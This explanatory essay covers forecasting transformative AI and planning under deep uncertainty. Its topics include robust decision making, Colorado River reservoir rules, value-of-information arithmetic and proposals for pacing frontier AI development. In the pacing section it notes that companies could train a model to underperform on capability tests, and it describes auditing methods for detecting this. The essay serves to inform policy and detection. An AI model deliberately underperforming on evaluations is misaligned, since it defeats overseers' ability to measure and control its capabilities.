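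Alexander's list of what AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do begins with conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else does. Long-range planning depends on these because governments want to know what their choices would change. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also slow to test, because if a condition has a 10% chance of coming true, about nine in ten such forecasts can never be scored.

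Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because whatever causes the condition may also affect the result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that warning signs of an AI accident will appear, and a government will probably pass an AI safety law if they do and probably won't if they don't.

| Situation | Chance the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
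| Warning signs | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| No warning signs | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Both combined | 50% | 25% | 16% |

The law reduces the risk in both situations. Yet a correct conditional forecast gives a 25% chance of an accident if the law passes and 16% if it doesn't, because the law mostly passes when danger is already high. This is why Alexander's second item is causal forecasts, which estimate what the law itself would change. A forecaster can get closer to a causal forecast by estimating each row separately. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

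The third item is AI progress itself, which the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. An AI system that bases its forecasts on human ones, or leans towards the status quo, could easily repeat their mistakes.

### A test that would settle it

Hatch wants people and AI systems to answer the same questions, starting at the same time, with the same information and scoring rules. Good Judgment would also include different time horizons. To test whether short-run parity holds over longer periods, an organizer could draw several hundred measurable quantities at random from many technologies, such as the cost of a battery, the number of heat pumps in use or an AI test score. Superforecaster teams, specialists and AI systems would each give probabilities for every quantity three months, one year, three years and ten years ahead, without seeing market prices or one another's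 answers. The organizer would compare their scores with those of two simple forecasts, "no change" and "the trend continues".

Whether better forecasters can see further ahead depends on how their advantage over those simple rules changes as the horizon lengthens. If the best forecasters at three months still clearly beat the trend at three years, planners would have a good reason to consult them about year ten. If everyone is only as accurate as the trend by then, planners may as well use the trend, which is free. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) offers a limited way to check this. It lets readers compare expert, community and AI forecasts and filter the questions by horizon, though not every group answered every question.

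The ten-year results would arrive in the late 2030s. For a quicker answer, the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilizations over thousands of years. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see the range of outcomes, or change one decision and measure its effect, so they can score every conditional and causal forecast. They could use the same games to check whether skill at forecasting ten turns ahead carries over to two hundred. But the game has a fixed list of technologies, so it cannot test how well forecasters allow for inventions nobody has thought of.

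## How can one choose a plan when no forecast can be trusted?

People who have to build a power plant or divide a river's water now cannot wait until the late 2030s to learn which forecasters can predict ten years ahead. Often they don't need to know. If one plan is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities, they only need to know whether the probability falls within that range. When even that is in doubt, they can look for a plan that does tolerably well in every future, or one that is easy to change.

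### Three plans for one invention

Suppose an electricity company expects somebody to invent a cheap way of storing power for months, but doesn't know whether the invention will arrive early (within ten years) or late. Under plan A, the company redesigns its network around storage now. Under plan B, it builds gas plants that take thirty years to pay for themselves. Under plan C, it hedges by building fewer gas plants and setting aside some land for storage. The company scores the results out of 100.

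| Plan | Score if early | Score if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 45 | 70 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

With hindsight, C is never the best plan. But the company has to choose beforehand, and one way to do so is to compare expected values, which weight each score by its probability. If p is the chance of early arrival, these are

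A: 50 + 10p  B: 80 − 70p  C: 70 − 25p

C beats B when p is above 10/45, or about 22%, and beats A when p is below 20/35, or about 57%. Three forecasters who put the chance at 25%, 40% and 55% disagree by more than a factor of two, yet all of them should choose C. Paying for a study that moves the estimate from 35% to 42% would be a waste of money, because C would still be the best choice.

A company that can't say even roughly how likely early arrival is can compare regrets instead. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is again C. A company that cared only about its worst possible score would instead choose A, which never scores below 50. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), traces the minimax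 regret rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who saw it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities.

### A handful of stories

Planners first have to choose which futures to consider. In scenario planning, they write a few detailed stories about how the world might develop and ask how each plan would fare in each. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s, after its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened.

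The National Research Council lists scenarios among forecasting methods, and Mullins graded them as forecasts. But a scenario can be useful to a planner even if it doesn't come true. A scenario in which cheap storage arrives in 2031 and new gas plants stand idle would show the electricity company what is wrong with plan B, however likely it is.

Writing several stories also makes it more likely that one resembles the real future. Lempert and colleagues recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmissions, and another expected three hours to be a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which prediction to believe, but someone who planned for both would have been better prepared than someone who picked the wrong one.

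The method's weakness is that a few stories cover very little of what could happen. If the company's planners never imagine early storage, plan B will pass every test they set.

### Running plans through many futures

Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to test plans against far more futures than people could write down. It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which those deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. That is a broader idea than Knight's uncertainty, because Lempert and colleagues also include disagreement about what counts as a good outcome. The method works roughly like this:

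1. The people with a stake in the decision list the actions they could take, the things they don't know and the results they care about.
2. Analysts build a model that combines the unknowns into hundreds or even millions of futures, and run each plan through them.
3. They search for futures in which a plan has high regret and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the plan to deal with these failures and run it again.

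A robust plan has fairly low regret across a wide range of futures, judged by the different values of the people involved. Those people should also know in which futures the plan still fails, so they can decide whether to accept the risk.

Because the aim is to find a plan's weaknesses, Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. Analysts can remove an implausible future later if it turns out to affect the choice. Including such futures would make a forecast worse, but it is useful for testing a plan, just as it is useful to test a bridge with a load that will probably never cross it.

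They demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, using four measures of success. No fixed policy was robust. A policy that set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted every year to reach them also failed badly in some futures. It became robust when the government would relax a milestone if costs exceeded a limit. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) calls this a "safety valve" and suggests one for climate policy, to cut emissions while limiting the cost. The team then tested the policy against surprises that colleagues had invented to break with current trends. The model was very simple, and the team offered the result as a demonstration rather than as advice to governments.

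### Sharing out the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico, and the rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. RAND helped bring robust decision making into a 2012 study of the river. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that the study found saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater to be consistently effective.

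The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, has since used these methods to compare new rules. Its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) says that the agency's earlier probability projections "did not convey the actual risks" and contributed to too little protection against drought. The agency had been funding research into better predictions since 2004, with limited success. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that a risk percentage depends heavily on which river flows the analysts assume, and that scientists don't agree on which to assume.

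So the agency ran six sets of rules through 400 possible sequences of river flow, some much drier than anything on record. One test was whether Lake Powell would always stay above 3,500 feet. If it drops to 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and may not be able to release water reliably. The table gives volumes in millions of acre-feet a year, and the three states downstream normally receive 7.5 million.

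| Rules | Largest planned cut in deliveries | Futures in which Lake Powell always stays above 3,500 feet | Ten-year average flow at or below which it probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 8.1 |

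The two columns may rank Basic Coordination and Supply Driven differently because the percentages cover 2027 to 2039, while the flows cover only the first ten years.

The last column comes from the search for failures. An algorithm tried 15 measures of river flow, such as the driest single year and the wettest decade, to see which best separated the futures where a set of rules worked from those where it didn't. This figure is more useful than the percentage because people can compare it with the real river without agreeing on how likely each future is. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet. If they were repeated, Basic Coordination and Supply Driven would probably fail, but the preferred rules would not.

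In July the Bureau of Reclamation considered its preferred rules "reasonably unlikely" to fail this test within ten years, which now looks optimistic. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), published in December, puts the average flow over the past seven years at 10.3 million acre-feet. If that continued for a decade, the average would be only 2% above the flow at which the preferred rules probably fail. That margin is too small to rely on because the threshold is approximate.

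More protective rules were available, but protecting the reservoirs generally means delivering less water. The analysis could show how much each degree of protection would reduce deliveries, but not who should go without the water. In June, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reported that negotiations between the states were deadlocked and that the government would impose a ten-year plan if they couldn't agree. The government imposed the plan in August, after both lakes had fallen to record lows. By December, according to the Colorado River Research Group, the talks had failed and Nevada had gone to court.

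### Plans that change course

In August, the Interior Department (2026) adopted an adaptive plan that fixes broad limits until 2036 but sets detailed rules for only two years at a time. The preferred rules on which it is based also require officials to consult on further action if forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000. Planners call an observation such as the forecast lake level a signpost, and the threshold for acting on it a trigger.

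*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) recommends committing to short-term actions and setting up a framework to guide later ones. A later account of the approach, *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019), describes how planners estimate when each action will stop meeting its goals, then draw the possible sequences of actions like lines on a metro map, with points for switching between them.

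The electricity company could start with plan C and switch later. Suppose switching loses the company 4 points and it otherwise gets the full score of its new plan. Switching to A is worthwhile if the gain, 35p − 20, is more than 4, so p, the chance of early arrival, has to rise above 69%. Switching to B is worthwhile if p falls below 13%. Between those figures the company should keep C. It can't observe p directly, so it needs to watch a signpost that would change its estimate, such as the cost of storing power at the first pilot plants.

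A signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. If storage sites take five years to build, a signpost that typically appears two years before the technology is of little use. The company would do better to start some of the slow work, such as getting permits, before it sees the signpost.

People may also ignore a trigger when acting on it is painful. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices or leave them to somebody else. They note that a promise to study a construction project's environmental effects wins the most support when everyone believes the findings will decide whether the project goes ahead. Occasionally it is better not to be flexible, because an opponent may give way first if they know the other side won't back down.

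### When waiting is worth its cost

Instead of starting with C, the company could keep all three plans open and wait for news. If the chance of early arrival is 40%, C has an expected score of 60. A company that knew the arrival date in advance would choose A in an early future and B in a late one, for an expected score of

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 72

Perfect information is therefore worth 12 points, and no study or delay can be worth more than that.

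Real news is less reliable. Suppose a pilot project will point to the right answer 80% of the time. If it points to early arrival, the chance of early arrival rises to 73% and the company should choose A. If it points to late arrival, that chance falls to 14% and the company should choose B. The expected score with the pilot is 64.4, so the pilot is worth 4.4 points. A pilot that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because it would move the chance of early arrival to either 50% or 31%, and C is the best plan at both.

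Waiting is worthwhile if

expected score after the news − expected score of the best plan now > expected cost of waiting

This assumes that the company can still carry out all three plans after waiting. Suppose waiting loses 10 points if the technology arrives early, because the company will be unprepared, and nothing if it arrives late. At a 40% chance of early arrival, the expected loss is 4 points, so waiting for the pilot is just worthwhile. At 50%, the expected loss is 5 points but the news is worth only 4.5, so the company should adopt C immediately.

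Spending a little now can also keep a choice open. If the company acquires land for storage sites, it can build there later but doesn't have to, much as a stock option lets an investor buy shares at a fixed price. Lempert and colleagues describe how firms use real options analysis, a method adapted from stock option pricing, to value this kind of flexibility in factories and research.

### How much still depends on judgment?

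All of these methods still require judgment, because somebody has to choose the futures and score the results. Suppose the electricity company calls a plan robust if it scores at least 50. Plan A is then the most robust, because only it passes in both futures. If the pass mark is 45, C also passes in both. If it is 70, A passes in neither, while B and C pass if the technology is late.

The results also depend on the mix of futures. Plan B scores at least 50 in 75% of futures if a computer generates three late futures for every early one, but in only 25% if that ratio is reversed. The percentage can therefore depend on probabilities that nobody has defended. For this reason, the Bureau of Reclamation uses its percentages to rank plans rather than as chances of success, but the ranking may be unreliable too. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities*, another study of the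 Colorado River basin, warns that treating uncertain factors as independent and equally likely across their ranges could affect which policies look most robust. Analysts can repeat the comparison with other sets of futures and other pass marks. They can also report the conditions in which a plan fails, which depend less on the mix. Neither precaution accounts for an invention that nobody thought to include.

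Another problem with minimax regret is that a plan's regret depends on which other plans are considered. Suppose someone proposes a plan D that scores 90 if the technology arrives early and 0 if it arrives late. The best early score rises from 60 to 90, so every other plan's regret in the early future rises by 30.

| Plan | Worst regret without D | Worst regret with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 |
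| B | 50 | 80 |
| C | 15 | 45 |
| D | | 80 |

The rule now picks A instead of C, although the scores of A and C haven't changed and the company has no intention of adopting D. Anyone who wanted A could get it chosen by adding D to the list. Expected value doesn't have this flaw. At a 40% chance of early arrival, D's expected score is 36 and C is still best with 60. A planner who uses regret should first remove any plan that nobody would carry out, then check whether the choice survives adding or dropping others. (D is not always foolish. As Lempert and colleagues accept, an entrepreneur who would risk a great deal for a huge gain may reasonably care most about the few futures that offer one.)

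Many decision theorists think that people should use probabilities anyway. Savage himself proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. If the company's scores measure what it cares about, choosing C amounts to betting that the chance of early arrival is between 22% and 57%, and on this view the company should ask whether it believes that.

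Ignoring probabilities can lead to a poor choice. If everyone agrees that early arrival has only a 1% chance, B has an expected score of about 79 and C about 70, but a company using minimax regret would still choose C. It would give up ten points in 99 cases out of 100 to avoid a large regret in the other one. Long-range probabilities are also worth using when they are as well calibrated as those of Tetlock's nuclear specialists.

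The reply is more convincing for groups than for individuals. Seven states that disagree about the future flow of a river have no single set of probabilities with which to calculate the best plan, but they might still accept the same plan for different reasons. Lempert and colleagues find probabilities most useful late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter. They advise asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Someone who thinks the chance of early storage is between 20% and 25% can't tell whether B or C is better. But across that range the two plans' expected scores are never much more than a point apart, so choosing the wrong one would lower the expected score only slightly.

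## How should preparation for transformative AI allow for wrong forecasts?

People preparing for transformative AI can act too late, too early, or on the wrong thing. Anyone who plans around a single date risks any of these errors, since forecasters in 2026 put the main events anywhere from 2027 to past 2050.

Some of the harm from acting too late is permanent. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, the company cannot recover the copies. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that developers be able to stop people and AI systems from stealing their critical software if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. A company that waits until then to start work on its security will probably finish too late.

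Acting too early can also lead to deaths, though the victims are harder to identify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he accepts that slowing it down has a downside, but he argues for doing so anyway. Early rules can also outlast their purpose. From 1865, British law required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle, at first with a red flag, and Parliament exempted light cars only in 1896.

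A wrong forecast can lead a government to prepare for the wrong thing. One that had relied on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario would have spent heavily on defenses against AI propaganda, which grew less than he feared.

### The evidence dilemma

The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

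The harm from waiting depends on how much warning there will be. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and put into effect. If clear evidence of a danger appears five years before the worst harm, waiting for that evidence makes little difference. If it appears six months before, waiting for it amounts to deciding to have no law in time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

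Two people can agree on when AGI will arrive but want opposite policies. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about extinction expect AGI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. She asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics, and then to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. Someone who answers "two" can expect governments to have time to react, unlike someone who answers "a hundred".

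### Early, late or any date

People can reasonably prepare for AGI to arrive early even if they don't think that is the most likely outcome. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford, argued for giving extra weight to risks that might come early, because more people will have worked on the later ones by the time they arrive. If AGI arrives in 2028, only people already working on its safety can do much, whereas by 2050 a whole generation of researchers will have had time to work on the problem, with a much better idea of what AGI looks like.

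Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives early. Suppose also that a year of work aimed at early arrival would do five times as much good, if AGI does arrive early, as a year aimed at late arrival would do if it arrives late. The expected value is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the first and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the second, so the next year of work should go to early arrival even though it is less likely. The factor of five is the weak point in this calculation, because if two years are too short to achieve anything, work aimed at early arrival is worth less than work aimed at late arrival, however soon AGI comes.

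The argument for spreading effort across dates is that the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth. Let the benefit grow with the square root of the money spent, so that four times the money does twice as much good. A funder who gives a share x of the budget to early arrival should then make

1.5 × √x + 0.7 × √(1 − x)

as large as possible. The best x is 82%, which leaves 18% for later dates. The table shows what happens if the funder adopts this split and a 30% chance turns out to have been a bad estimate.

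| Chance of early arrival the funder should have used | Best share for early arrival | Benefit lost by giving it 82% | Benefit lost by giving it everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| 30% | 82% | 0% | 9% |
| 60% | 98% | 5% | 1% |

If the forecast is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the divided budget loses less than a tenth of its value. The numbers are invented, but the losses generally stay small because moving some money from one use to the other changes the total very little near the best split.

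The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer policies that don't depend on when AGI arrives. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adopt new tools slowly. They distrust policies based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. They would rather build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Better defended computer networks, for example, are worth having whether AGI arrives soon, decades from now or never. They also support protecting whistleblowers and tracking how AI fails in use.

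Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they did not mean minor or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint article with Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project, who expect far more abrupt change. Both sides agreed that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if people deployed it widely. They also agreed that governments should require more transparency and watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

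Events since then have supported each side on a different point. AI solved famous mathematical problems decades before most researchers expected, which is hard to reconcile with gradual progress in what AI can do. Its effect on GDP and employment is still small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Resilience also has a limit that doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives, because a society can recover from a disaster only if it is still in control afterward.

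Others would hold back on new rules until the harms are clearer. They have in mind a problem that David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is expensive to alter. Supporters of waiting can add that laws on fraud, negligence and product safety already apply to AI, and that a bad rule can last for decades, as the one requiring a person to walk in front of cars did.

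This is a good argument against rules that are hard to repeal, but not against precautions that are easy to drop. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was probably exaggerated, but acting on it did little harm.

### Tests instead of dates

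A developer can promise to act when its models reach a certain ability rather than on a chosen date. Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023 and said at that year's AI safety summit in Britain that it expected to learn "a vast amount" about how to make such commitments workable.

A test may not give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model could. If Anthropic had committed to act only after proof, the old safeguards would have stayed in place.

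The advantage of a test over a date is clearest when a trend breaks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

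Suppose that just before the change, a government had wanted a safeguard in place by the time the loss fell another 0.1. At the old pace that drop would have taken four and a half years, so the government might have scheduled the safeguard for 2030. At the new pace the drop took less than eight months. A rule set to take effect once the loss had fallen by that amount would have applied in autumn 2026.

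Even the better rule would have failed if the safeguard took a year to build, since the loss now falls by more than 0.1 a year. So a developer using a capability trigger still has to forecast how long the safeguard will take and how fast AI will improve in the meantime. The developer can shorten that forecast by setting an earlier trigger for starting work on the safeguard.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using loss in this way. Developers would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behavior to a given standard. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on the next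 stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

A company could also cheat a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They think limits on loss would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI down.

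Companies can also cheat on direct tests of ability by training a model to underperform on them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that the company trained it to underperform.

The same proposal includes a rule that needs very little forecasting. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow companies down a great deal if AI can substantially speed up its own development, but only a little if it can't, because their older models would then be nearly as useful for research as their new ones. People could therefore accept the rule whether or not they expect an intelligence explosion.

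At the other extreme, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if assessors do it well. It also depends the most on forecasters' skill. At 1% a month each, three companies would run a combined risk of about 40% in 17 months, so an error of half a percentage point in the monthly estimates would make a large difference. There are also no past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against.

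*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can tell in advance when the critical period will be, so a government that pauses too soon may use up its slowdown before the extra time would help much. It recommends limits that a government can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when more capable AI can help with safety research. This is slightly at odds with its wish for a pause as soon as possible, though it wants the early pause mainly to leave time for a deal with China.

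### Compute thresholds in law

Laws often cover AI models based on the computing power used to train them, because developers know roughly how much they will need before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

A fixed computing threshold relies on a forecast that models will keep becoming dangerous at about the same amount of computing. Better algorithms make that forecast wrong. In the image-recognition example that Davidson used, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. If language models improved at that rate, then after five years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about a fifteenth of the computing, well below the European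 threshold.

The threshold can also become too low. The largest training run of 2024, the year the AI Act came into force, used about five times the computing power of the Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed the threshold, and regulators have to spend time on systems that no longer worry anyone. The same threshold can still be too high to catch small, efficient models.

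Lawmakers did foresee some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate a model that falls below it, while California requires officials to review its definitions every year. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, as long as somebody keeps it up to date, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Paying for information

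Reporting requirements hardly depend on forecasts, because they are useful on almost any timeline and the reports can show which timeline is right. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Larsen and Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies also disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. If the share used to improve AI rose sharply while the share used to serve customers fell, outsiders would have a sign that a company was relying on AI to develop AI. A government could later use the same records to enforce a limit.

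Such information can be very useful. METR's work inside Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. Amodei now wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and the AI Futures Project supports this, though it disagrees with him about much else.

Information only helps if someone can still act on it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, supports the state laws that make companies describe their safety practices. But it argues that transparency is no longer enough because AI is accelerating, and it calls for governments to play a larger part.

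### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

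*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the six weeks into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

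How can six weeks shrink to two or three days? Mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can go on finding better methods, testing them on a smaller scale and improving existing models. What they lose is six weeks' use of the next model. If that model would have made research s times as fast, and everything else stays the same, the final delay is

42 days × (1 − 1/s)

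This is far simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows how much depends on what the next AI system can do for research.

| Speed of research with the next model | Final delay |
|---|---|
| 5% faster | 2 days |
| 8% faster | 3 days |
| 30% faster | 10 days |
| Twice as fast | 21 days |

One would therefore expect a delay of two to three days if the next model were only slightly better at AI research than the one Anthropic already has. If it were much better, the six weeks would matter more.

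The time lost also depends on what happens when the run finally starts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two possibilities. A company that pauses may catch up with where it would have been, because it resumes with better methods and more chips, or it may resume at its old rate and lose all the time it paused. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A company that caught up completely would not lose even the two days, while one that stopped all its work and caught up on none of it would lose the full 42. The loss would also be close to 42 days if dangerous capabilities depended on the large training run itself and not on the research around it.

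A further assumption is that the rest of the industry doesn't matter. If another company is going to reach dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic doesn't change when they arrive, unless the others also slow down or lose the chance to copy Anthropic's work. If Anthropic is ahead, the delay has an effect only until a rival overtakes it.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's figure. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay could greatly weaken Anthropic's position while giving the world a few extra days. This is a good reason to want a law that slows every company at once, as Amodei does.

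The two to three days measure only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may have been worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on the same date. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic will do this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

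Measures that apply repeatedly or limit research directly have much larger modeled effects than delaying a single training run. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to test waiting periods like the one Anthropic adopted.

| Measure | Event | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
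| 14-day wait before using each new model for research (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| At most 15% of computing power for improving AI (Larsen and Dean) | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

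The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its forecasting model, so they share its mistakes. A few months earlier, that forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's report implied below 4%. The ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the number of days.

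*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which the task time horizon grows half as fast if computing power does, so a four-month doubling time would become eight months. But the model assumes that AI software cannot keep improving itself without more chips. If that is wrong, limiting the growth of computing power will slow AI much less than the model predicts.

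Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland thinks even a year or two is too little. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and he doubts that anyone is close to knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

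These disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the figure of two to three days, because they are about how hard it is to make AI safe and what China would do. Better forecasts of AI progress would not settle either question.

### Choices for individuals and funders

For an individual, the date when AI takes over their job matters most if a choice takes effort now and brings benefits much later. Suppose four years of training would double what someone contributes each year. If AI takes over the job in T years, starting work today gives T units of work and training first gives 2 × (T − 4), so training is better if T is more than eight. The person only needs to judge whether AI is likely to take over the job within eight years, and could choose a course that is still useful if they leave halfway. Keeping some savings and learning to work with AI make about as much sense whichever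 date in this debate is right.

Funders face the same choice. If AGI is two years away, a ten-year endowment for a new institute will mostly be spent too late, and the money would do more if it went to people who can start this month. If AGI is twenty years away, training new researchers may be the best use of the money. Incident databases, secure software and outside testing of AI models are worth paying for in either case. Funders can also pay out longer grants in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue.
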